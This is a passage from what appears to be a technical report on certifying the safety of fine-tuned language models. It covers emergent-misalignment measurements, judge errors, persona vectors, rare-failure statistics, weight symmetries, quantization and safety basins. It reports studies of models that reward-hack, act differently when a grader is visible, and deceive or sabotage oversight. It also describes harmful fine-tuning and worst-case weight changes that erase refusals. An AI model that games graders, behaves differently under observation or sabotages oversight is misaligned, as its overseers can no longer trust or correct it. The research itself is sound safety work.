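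*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that average harmlessness scores also depend on the choice of questions, and can range from 73 to 99 across them. Context can matter even more. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the training data, the rate was 22% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25% for one with 90%. The same cue produced even higher rates in GPT-4.1. The "teaching a class" control, which had looked harmless in the original tests, gave misaligned answers 7% of the time in GPT-4.1 when the questions were framed like its training data.

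Certifying in advance is difficult for a publisher because the contexts most likely to reveal a problem depend on the customer's data, which the publisher hasn't seen.

Judges also make mistakes, and some are too lenient while others are too strict. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers, and 13 of its 14 errors passed an unsafe answer as safe. The judge in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) was too strict. People relabelled as safe 11% of the answers it had called unsafe, but disagreed with under 2% of its "safe" labels. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven judges on 35,508 answers. One judge flagged 69% of the safe answers, and no judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe answers to one type of disguised request.

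These errors carry over into the certificate. The two judges in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* wrongly flagged six and seven of the 185 answers as unsafe. At that error rate, a perfectly safe model would score about 0.97 at best and fail a threshold of 0.99. Lenient errors are more dangerous, because people measure a judge's error rate on the answers of ordinary models, while a certificate has to hold for every model in the ball, including any that give the kind of unsafe answer the judge misses.

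A model's description of itself can be wrong, so it can't replace a judge. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of one model, each on a different harmful dataset, and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. Three of the six picked the aligned description every time. But when those three answered 350 test questions ten times each, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions.

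### Directions inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) linked character traits to directions in the space of activations, and named these directions persona vectors. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the recipe. The researcher instructs the model to show a trait, then to avoid it, and records its activations h while it answers:

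v = (average h over answers that show the trait) − (average h over answers that don't)

Projecting a new answer's activations onto v gives a trait score. Adding a multiple of v to the activations (steering) strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it.

A model's internal activations can change before its behaviour does. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into individual features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all their misaligned models. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, this feature's activation had risen, but the judged misalignment score was still 0%.

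How well the scores work depends on the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) instructed a model to show traits at five strengths. The instructed strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for toxicity, empathy and three other traits, but only 34% for hallucination (making things up). Zeng and colleagues applied the recipe to 53 traits in two models. In gpt-oss-20b it failed for "evil" because the model refused to write the evil examples, which left nothing to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant of the model did work. Still, a model's refusals can make the standard recipe fail on the trait that matters most for a safety certificate.

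Trait scores don't track refusals either. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations. During training, they added the hallucination vector to the models' activations, which was meant to keep the models from learning the trait, and they removed it before testing.

| Model | HarmBench attacks that succeeded, without steering | With strongest steering | Hallucination score, with strongest steering |
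|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The steered models refused far more often but still made things up. Much of the gain probably came from undoing the damage fine-tuning had done to refusals. Results varied even across refusal benchmarks, since the steered Qwen2.5-7B still complied with 25% to 30% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a third benchmark.

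Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in a model's activations. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the default assistant. The difference is a direction called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how far the model is from its usual character.

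Models moved along this axis during ordinary conversations, staying close to the assistant when helping with code or writing and drifting away when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. To test whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then sent it a harmful request. The model's position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the default persona is therefore a warning sign, but it is a poor definition of being unsafe.

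The same experiments show that the phrase "the persona of θ'" is underspecified. The three models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when given only harmful questions, and 65% to 89% of the time when a prompt first assigned them a character likely to comply. Each model's weights were the same in both cases, so a certificate has to specify the prompts and the length of conversation it covers.

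A property based on a direction has another weakness over a ball, because researchers compute the direction from the activations of θ, and a different θ' may represent the same trait differently. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors for four traits remained informative across stages of training. This is encouraging, but ordinary training doesn't search for the worst model in a ball. A simple limit on activations also doesn't necessarily translate into one on weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but removing them from the weight updates had no effect.

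### Behaviour in agent tasks

An agent test gives the model tools and a goal, then checks what it does. Some agent tests need no judge because the outcome is a recorded fact, such as whether the model altered the tests its code was supposed to pass.

They can reveal problems that conversation doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This model, "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on graded tasks. It did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible, it would do things it otherwise refused. Wang and colleagues found a milder case. Their model, trained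 to cheat on coding problems, scored 0% on their misalignment questions but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight.

Agent tests cover only the scenarios that somebody builds, and they have to be long to catch drift that starts late. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding conversations of at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 leading models through much longer coding sessions and found substantial drift in some. The drift began almost immediately in some models and after tens of steps in others, while one model hardly drifted.

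### Average scores and rare failures

Most of these measures are averages and, like an averaged output budget, can hide serious failures on a few prompts. A mean score of 0.99 could come from a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt, or from one that always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others. In the second case, anyone who finds a bad prompt can produce the failure every time.

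Small failure rates also add up over many queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At ten million queries a day, a score of 0.99 means 100,000 expected failures, and a failure rate of one in a million means ten.

Testing for such low rates takes a lot of trials. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives

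n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n clean trials, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. By the same rule, 240 clean answers in the standard open-question test support only a rate below 1.25%. Even that bound is too optimistic, because the answers come from only eight questions and are little evidence about other questions.

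The rule assumes that testers draw prompts from the same distribution as users do, so it gives no protection against someone who searches for a bad prompt. It also assumes a perfect judge. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers would produce about 90,000 false alarms in three million trials, which people would have to check. If the judge catches only a share r of real failures, the bound weakens to 3/(rn). At r = 0.14, three million trials with no flagged failures would bound the failure rate at about seven in a million.

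Some methods try to estimate the probability of rare failures with less compute. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's activations to identify partial answers that are heading towards a failure, and takes more samples from those. This improves the estimate, but a certificate needs an upper bound that holds with stated confidence.

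The bound must also hold for every model in the ball. One way to extend the rule of three is to call a trial clean only if a certifier proves that no model in the ball fails on it. If the developer fixes the ball before drawing the prompts, three million clean trials, each with its own proof, would then support a failure rate below one in a million for all the models at once. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the safety margin for average scores, would need about 1.5 trillion prompts to shrink that margin to one in a million.

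### Leaving room for harmless changes

Even harmless fine-tuning changes how a model answers. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. Training on insecure code shifted the distribution of answers by an average of 2.03 bits of KL divergence. Training on secure code, the harmless control, shifted it by 0.57 bits. A property requiring the persona to stay the same would flag such changes, as would a limit on movement along the Assistant Axis.

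If the property instead limits harm, it needs a definition of harm. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. A formal tone, a pirate's voice or better algebra does not affect whether an answer counts as misaligned. Refusal lists need more care, because a security firm may have a good reason to ask questions that a general assistant should decline. The list should contain only requests that the model must refuse for every customer.

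Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model less safe. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models on ordinary maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity data. With standard training on larger amounts of data, the models became easier to jailbreak (to talk out of their safety training) and endorsed more statements typical of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. If such a model falls below the threshold, a certificate should count it as a violation, even though the training data was harmless.

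*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores each fine-tuned model by how far it has moved from the original, and compares it with a matched harmless control. That is the right way to find out what caused a change. An absolute limit is better for a certificate, because users are exposed to all of a model's failures, including those the original model already had.

A workable property might then be that, for every θ' in the domain and every context c on a published list, the probability of a harmful answer or action is at most p_c. The list would include long conversations, assigned characters and agent tasks as well as plain questions. Each context has its own limit, so good behaviour in one can't make up for failures in another, and the limit can be stricter for an agent with access to a bank account than for a chatbot that writes poems.

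## Choosing how to measure distance between two sets of weights

A property with a separate limit for each context still needs a domain, the set of models that must satisfy it. If the domain is a ball, the publisher must choose how to measure distance between two sets of weights, and that choice determines which customers' models the certificate covers.

### What each distance makes small

Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, sparse edits and quantization are common changes to released models. A sparse edit changes only a few chosen weights. Quantization rounds every weight to one of a small number of levels to save memory.

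It is easy to calculate how far rounding moves a weight. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, describe the simplest scheme. Take a small group of weights, find the smallest and the largest, and place 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels from one to the other, where b is the number of bits. For weights between −0.05 and 0.05, the gap between levels is

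s = 0.1 / (2ᵇ − 1)

which is 0.0067 at 4 bits and 0.00039 at 8 bits. Rounding to the nearest level moves a weight by at most s/2. If the errors spread evenly over that range, their typical size (root mean square) is s/√12.

The table shows each kind of change applied to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose weights have a typical size of 0.02. Its L2 norm is 0.02 × 4,096, or about 82. The table's last column gives the L2 size of the change divided by that norm. The sizes of the first three changes are invented to show how much the distance measures differ.

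| Change | L∞ | L2 | Weights changed | Rank | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, each weight moves 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.8 | 16.8 million | up to 4,096 | 1% |
| Rank-1 LoRA, each weight moves 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.1 | 16.8 million | 1 | 5% |
| Sparse edit, 100 weights move 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 100 | at most 100 | 6% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.0002 | 0.5 | nearly all | about 4,096 | 0.6% |
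| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.0033 | 7.9 | nearly all | about 4,096 | 10% |

Under L∞, the sparse edit is 2,500 times as large as the full fine-tune, but it is by far the smallest change if we count the weights changed. Under L2, it is close in size to 4-bit rounding, although it changes only 100 weights and rounding changes millions.

Like the rank, the number of changed weights can't define a domain on its own, because someone allowed to change only 100 weights could set each to a million. A small limit on either one also excludes almost every quantized model. A customer who adds a LoRA update and then stores the sum in 8 bits no longer has a low-rank change, because the rounding error has nearly full rank.

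L2 and L∞ limit the size of a change to the weights but ignore its direction, which strongly affects how much damage the change does. Chen and colleagues found that random changes left benchmark scores intact at L2 lengths where the most damaging change destroyed them.

### Different weights, same function

All these distances compare weights, but the safety property concerns what a model does, and different weights can produce identical behaviour. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A single ReLU unit with input weight u and output weight v computes v · max(0, u·x). With u = v = 1, an input of 3 gives 3. With u = 100 and v = 0.01, the input becomes 300, passes through the ReLU unchanged, and is scaled back to 3. The two units give the same output for every input, but the L2 distance between (1, 1) and (100, 0.01)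 is √(99² + 0.99²), or about 99.

Within a ball of radius 0.01 around (1, 1), the unit's output can change by at most about 1.4%, which happens when both weights grow by about 0.007. Within a ball of the same radius around (100, 0.01), the output weight can fall to 0, which erases the unit, or rise to 0.02, which doubles its output. So the same radius can allow very different changes to the same function, depending on which weights represent it.

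Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They were criticising a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data, that training finds "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the error. Multiplying one ReLU layer by a positive number α and dividing the next by α leaves the network's function unchanged. If α shrinks the first of these layers until its L2 norm is ε, the ball of radius ε around the rescaled weights contains a network with that layer set to zero, which gives the same answer to every input. Any flat solution can therefore be rescaled into one that computes the same function but looks sharp.

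This problem is worse for a safety certificate. Rescaling a ReLU network can shrink a layer to a norm of ε/2 without changing the network's behavior. The ball of radius ε around that layer then contains every possible layer of that norm, including whichever one makes the model least safe. So for any radius, however small, a ReLU network has an equivalent version that almost certainly can't be certified at that radius.

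The volume of a certified region is no better a measure. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a ReLU network, apart from trivial ones, lies in a connected region of infinite volume where the error stays about the same. A region can have a large volume because it contains many copies of nearly the same model.

### The same problem in transformers

Language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that combine information from different words and feed-forward layers that process each word separately. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists changes to the weights that leave a transformer's function unchanged.

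The simplest symmetry is permutation. The order of the hidden units in a feed-forward layer is arbitrary, so a layer with ten units has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent arrangements. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, so their order is arbitrary too.

Rescaling also carries over to the many feed-forward layers that are gated. A gated layer multiplies the input by two matrices separately, passes one of the results through a non-linear function, and then multiplies the two results together. You can multiply the matrix whose result skips the non-linear function by 100 and divide the following matrix by 100 without changing the output, as with the ReLU unit.

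Attention allows a much larger family of changes. Each head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which together determine how strongly each word draws on each of the others. Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ matters, so you can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M, such as a rotation, if you also multiply W_K by the inverse transpose of M. For example, flipping the sign of every entry in both matrices leaves the product unchanged, but the L2 distance between the old and new pairs is twice the norm of the pair, the largest distance possible between two pairs with that norm. Some models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which rules out many choices of M but not the sign flip.

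da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, calculate that such symmetries make half the weights redundant in an attention layer with a single full-width head. The share is smaller in real models, which split the layer into narrower heads. With 32 separate heads in a model of width 4,096, it is at most 1 in 64, or about a million redundant dimensions per attention layer.

LoRA has the same ambiguity, because multiplying B by 100 and dividing A by 100 leaves BA unchanged. A certificate that covers LoRA models should measure distance by the product BA, not by the sizes of A and B.

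One of these symmetries would let a publisher inflate the advertised radius. In many transformers, each layer adds its result to a running total, and the next layer normalises that total before using it, which removes its overall scale. Suppose the publisher multiplies every matrix whose output goes directly into the total by 1,000, including the one that supplies the initial vector for each word. In the design that Li and Shen analyse, the outputs stay the same, but a ball over those matrices can now have a radius 1,000 times as large while containing exactly the same functions.

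These symmetries also explain part of the apparent distance between real models. Li and Shen aligned pairs of independently trained language models using function-preserving changes, then tested models along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The error hardly rose along the line for models with 160 million weights, and rose a little for models with billions of weights. Without the alignment, the models in between are much worse.

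It is probably infeasible to list all equivalent weights. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) does not claim to do so, and points out that some equivalences depend on the particular weights. In its example, a ReLU unit never activates on the inputs it receives, so its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the function.

### Fixing one file as the centre

The simplest fix is to name one released file and measure every distance from it. The claim that every θ' within ε of this file is safe then has a definite meaning, however many equivalent files exist. Customers start from that file, and ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to turn it into a sign-flipped copy. The publisher can also rescale the file before release, without changing the model's behaviour, so that lopsided units like (100, 0.01) become balanced ones like (1, 1).

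This doesn't make radii comparable between models. A radius of 5 around one company's model may allow far more change than a radius of 50 around another's.

Standard software can also move the weights a long way while barely changing the model's behavior. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, describe quantization methods that rotate the weights, or shift scale between the weights and the activations, which can reduce the rounding error. The resulting file may lie far outside the ball. If the customer knows what the software did, they can undo the rotation or rescaling before measuring the distance. Otherwise, someone has to search for the equivalent file nearest to the original. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU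 Network Parameterizations*, warn that the distance to that nearest file may be hard to compute even when rescaling is the only symmetry considered.

### Measuring a change relative to the weights

Another repair is to measure each change as a fraction of the weight it alters. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, use this idea to make the flatness of a solution independent of rescaling. In its L2 form, the ball contains every change Δ with

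√( Σ (Δᵢ / |wᵢ|)² ) ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.01, the output of the ReLU unit can change by about 1.4% around both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). Around the second point, the output weight can now move by only 0.0001.

This formula freezes any weight that equals zero and barely lets weights near zero move. Kwon and colleagues therefore divide by |wᵢ| + η, where η is a small constant, though the resulting measure is no longer exactly invariant. With η = 0.01, the 0.01 weight can move twice as far as before, while a weight of 1 can move only 1% farther.

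Scaling by individual weights also misses the symmetries of attention. Da Silva and colleagues fix this by treating all equivalent sets of weights as a single point and measuring along the shortest paths between such points. Flatness measured this way was a better predictor of transformers' performance on new data than earlier measures were. But they had to approximate the paths, and a sound certificate requires knowing exactly which models its domain contains.

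A cruder option is the relative size of the change to each matrix, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, as in the last column of the table. Rescaling a whole matrix doesn't affect this ratio, although, as Kwon and colleagues note, rescaling individual units can. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, give a theoretical reason to use it. If r₁ to r_L are the relative changes to the L layers of a simple feed-forward network, then

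relative change in output ≤ C × [ (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r_L) − 1 ]

Ignoring C, a 1% change to each of 32 layers gives 37%, while a 10% change to each gives about 2,000%, because changes to different layers compound. A plain L2 distance doesn't account for this. In experiments, the error of a 16-layer network rose roughly exponentially with the relative size of the change, while that of a 2-layer network rose much more slowly.

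The bound is a poor basis for a certificate because C can be very large. It grows with κ, the ratio between the most and the least that any of the matrices can stretch a vector. With κ = 2 and 32 layers, C is at least 4³², or about 10¹⁹. κ must also cover the change ΔW, and the ratio is infinite for a low-rank change, so the theorem doesn't apply to LoRA. The theorem also doesn't cover attention.

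Malinovskii and colleagues offer more direct evidence for language models. They show that rounding raises a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by approximately

α₁r₁² + α₂r₂² + … + α_L r_L²

where each α is a constant for its layer. The prediction worked well for rounding to between 3 and 8 bits. It suggests giving stricter limits to layers with a larger α. But the theorem assumes that, within a layer, changes in all directions matter about equally. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) also stresses that the result is local, so it holds only for small changes. Rounding errors aren't aimed at anything, so the assumption suits them, but the sharp difference Chen and colleagues found between random and worst-case directions suggests that it fails for the changes a certificate most needs to cover. Perplexity is also not a measure of safety.

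For some networks, a distance between weights can rigorously bound the change in outputs. Gonon and colleagues multiply the weights along each path from input to output and compare the products. For the ReLU unit, the product is 1 in both versions, so the distance is zero. They prove that the output can change by at most this distance times a factor that depends on the input. The proof requires that no weight changes sign, and it doesn't cover attention, so it can't yet be applied to a whole language model.

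### The Fisher metric

One can also weight each direction by its effect on the model's output distribution. For a small change Δ, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) sets out, the KL divergence between the original and the changed model is approximately

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, has a row and a column for every weight. This gives the Fisher metric, in which the length of a small change is √(2 × KL).

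Suppose the ReLU unit receives an input of 1, and its output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The formula becomes ½(vΔu + uΔv)², where Δu and Δv are the changes to the two weights. If v decreases by 0.01, the formula gives 0.5 nats at (u, v) = (100, 0.01), where the decrease removes the unit's output, and only 0.00005 nats at (1, 1). The Fisher metric therefore distinguishes these two changes, although their L2 distance is the same.

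But the formula is reliable only close to the centre. If we start from (1, 1) and raise u while lowering v by the same amount, the formula gives a distance of zero. This is nearly right for a tiny move, since the product uv hardly changes. But at (2, 0) the unit is erased and the true divergence is 0.5 nats, while the formula still gives zero. A ball defined by this formula would therefore include the erased unit at any radius. Transformers also have directions along which the formula gives zero, according to *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*.

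The matrix is also far too big, with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Bernstein and colleagues call even writing it down intractable for modern networks. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) describes a method that approximates only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. The diagonal ignores how changes to different weights reinforce one another, so if n weights each push the output the same way, it can understate the divergence by a factor of n.

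F also depends on the prompts used to compute it, so it assigns zero distance to a change that affects outputs only on other prompts. A publisher who wants to limit KL divergence can do so directly with an output budget, which avoids the approximation.

The most practical way to define a ball of weights is probably to limit the relative change in each matrix separately, measured from a named file. This takes little compute, applies to attention and LoRA, and stops a change from concentrating in one small matrix. The proof still has to cover the worst direction within each limit.

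### How large a change rounding makes

Any such limit has to allow for quantization, which many people apply before running a model. For a model with 8 billion weights of the same typical size and range as in the table, rounding to 8 bits moves the weights by up to 0.0002 in L∞ and about 10 in L2. Rounding to 4 bits moves them by up to 0.0033 in L∞ and about 172 in L2.

An L2 ball just large enough to include the 4-bit version also includes a model in which one weight has changed by 172, more than 8,000 times the size of a typical weight. An L∞ box of 0.0033 excludes that model but includes changes with L2 lengths up to about 298.

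Saying that weights were rounded to 4 bits doesn't specify a distance either, because 4-bit formats differ. Egiazarian and colleagues study two formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, whose levels are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus the negatives. Each block of 16 or 32 weights has its own scale, which ideally maps the block's largest weight to 6. A weight that falls halfway between 4 and 6 then moves by a sixth of the largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.05, the move is 0.0083, or 2.5 times the maximum for evenly spaced levels. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) compares these formats with a third, HiF4, and finds that the mean squared error is 1.32 times as large for NVFP4 as for HiF4, and 1.89 times as large for MXFP4. L2 distance is proportional to the square root of mean squared error, so MXFP4 moves the same weights about 37% further than HiF4 does.

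Going from 8 bits to 4 with evenly spaced levels widens the gap between levels 17-fold, so the squared error, which predicts the rise in perplexity, grows 289-fold. This fits the usual experience that 8-bit models perform almost as well as the originals, while 4-bit models lose some accuracy. Egiazarian and colleagues found that MXFP4 could reduce a model's accuracy by about 10%, though the best rounding methods kept 98% to 99% of the original accuracy in large models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligned but Fragile* that compression can also weaken safety behaviour.

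Since only a few formats are popular, the publisher could round the model to each of them and certify a separate ball around each result. That would cover customers who use the model without fine-tuning it. It wouldn't necessarily cover those who fine-tune first and round afterwards, because the publisher hasn't seen the weights they are rounding. To be sure of including them, a ball needs a radius of at least the fine-tuning distance plus the rounding distance. By the table's figures, a limit below about 10% per matrix would exclude even the 4-bit version of the released model.

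## Setting the radius: how far fine-tuning moves a model and where behaviour changes

A limit loose enough to allow 4-bit copies might also allow unsafe models, depending on how far the weights can move before behaviour changes. If every model within some distance of the original were safe, the publisher could measure that distance and use it as the radius. Researchers have measured this distance in several ways since 2024, and their results differ by a factor of thousands depending on which direction the weights move.

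### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the weights of four open chat models (versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) and recorded when the models stopped refusing harmful requests. For each model, they drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to match the norm of that layer's weights, and added α times the scaled direction to the weights. At α = 0.1, each layer's weights therefore move by 10% of their norm. They gave each changed model 80 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

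For small values of α, the models refused about as often as before. Beyond a certain distance, their refusals vanished almost at once. Peng and colleagues named the region where the refusal rate barely changed the safety basin. By contrast, scores on maths, history and policy questions declined gradually from a peak at the original weights. A keyword test counts any output without a refusal as a successful attack, even gibberish, but Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently where attack success was high.

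They also proposed a score for comparing basins, called VISAGE. Draw α evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, leave out the points where every attack succeeds, and take the average of

100 − (attack success rate at α, in %)

Llama-2 had a VISAGE score of 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned both on 10 harmful examples. Attack success on the full list of 520 AdvBench requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2% for Llama-2, and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna. Llama-2 stayed slightly safer, but a four-point gap between two models is weak evidence that a higher VISAGE score predicts safety after fine-tuning, and neither model would have been fit to use. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones kept attack success at 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

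VISAGE can't be used to set a radius because it leaves out the points where every attack succeeds, so it measures the basin's depth rather than its width. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond it scores 100, and it would score the same if the cutoff were α = 0.4.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured VISAGE before and after fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, a harmless set of instructions and answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 as attack success rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 67.7 to 52.8 as attack success rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. The score tracked safety within each model but didn't predict which model would lose more of it, since Llama started with the lower score and ended up safer. This may be because Bach and colleagues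 calibrated the range of α separately for each model, which makes scores hard to compare between models.

The basin also depends on the prompt. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) from an earlier version of Mistral-7B, the model's VISAGE score fell from 74 to 21, although its weights were unchanged. The released model is also not always the safest point in its neighbourhood. Without its system prompt, a Vicuna model became safer after small random changes to its weights.

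### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Because fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random, Chen and colleagues compared weight changes of equal L2 length in three kinds of direction: random (average-case), worst-case, and those that fine-tuning takes. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, and tested general knowledge (MMLU), maths (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench).

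All four abilities had basins along random directions. Qwen2.5-7B kept its maths score of 0.84 under random noise of up to 0.0015 per weight. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. Larger models had larger basins, and Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice the size of the 7B model's. Part of the flatness comes from marking each answer as right or wrong, since a measure based on answer probabilities changed smoothly.

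The paper is inconsistent about where Qwen2.5-7B's safety basin ends. The raw safety score stays at its starting value up to noise of 0.001 per weight, a table of distances uses 0.003, and a statistical test uses 0.01. Over 7 billion weights, these noise levels correspond to L2 lengths of about 84, 251 and 837.

Chen and colleagues searched for the worst-case direction by training the weight change itself to do as much damage as possible. Every ability of every model collapsed at the smallest length they tried. Their search may have missed the worst direction, so the true worst case is at least this bad.

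A rough calculation shows how random and worst-case directions can differ so much. Suppose that safety falls in proportion to how far the weights move along one direction. A change of length r in that direction moves them the full r. A random change of the same length is spread over all n dimensions, so it typically moves them only r/√n in the dangerous direction. With 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000. If random changes become dangerous at a length of 251, a change in the worst direction would be equally dangerous at a length of 251/84,000, or about 0.003. Real networks aren't linear, so this only indicates the scale of the difference.

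Fine-tuning falls somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled each update to the same range of lengths:

- **Benign data.** The model's developer had fine-tuned it further on data similar to the original and released the result as Qwen2.5-7B-1M. Moving in this direction had much the same effect as moving at random.
- **Ordinary data.** One pass through Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a direction in which the basin was narrower and its sides steeper.
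- **Adversarial data.** Ten training steps on AdvBench gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly, while knowledge, maths and coding held up about as well as under random changes.

They also computed training directions from the insecure and secure code that Betley and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment. Safety failed much sooner in the insecure-code direction than in the secure-code direction, but general knowledge lasted about equally long in both.

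Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise because it is meant to improve the model. One of their own experiments casts doubt on this when both move the weights the same distance. They trained a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights and measured its loss (prediction error) on the kind of text it had learned from. Random noise of 0.035 per weight raised the loss from 3.05 to 7.41. Moving the weights in the direction of an Alpaca fine-tuning update caused the same increase at a hundredth of the distance.

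The experiment does support a weaker claim, that resistance to noise helps a model withstand fine-tuning. When noise was added to the weights throughout training, moving the same distance along an Alpaca update raised the loss only to 4.95. Publishers may therefore be able to widen a model's basin before release, although this test measured forgetting rather than safety.

### How far real fine-tunes move

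The next table combines the distances that Chen and colleagues measured with three from *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026). *Safety Anchor* trained a model on harmful examples while holding it close to the original, and used an automated moderator to count harmful answers. Its main experiments used LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change | L2 distance | Effect on safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
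| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on AdvBench | 0.071 | safeguards collapse | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | no score given | Chen and colleagues |
| Harmful training under a distance limit, step 60 | 0.90 | harmful score of 8% | Lu, Sha and colleagues |
| The same training, step 600 | 0.88 | harmful score of 73% | Lu, Sha and colleagues |
| Training on harmless tasks | more than 2 | no score given | Lu, Sha and colleagues |
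| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | no score given | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B back to its pretrained base model | 26 | the base model has had no safety training | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | direction about as safe as a random one | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B with random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 | average safety score of at least 0.9 | Chen and colleagues |
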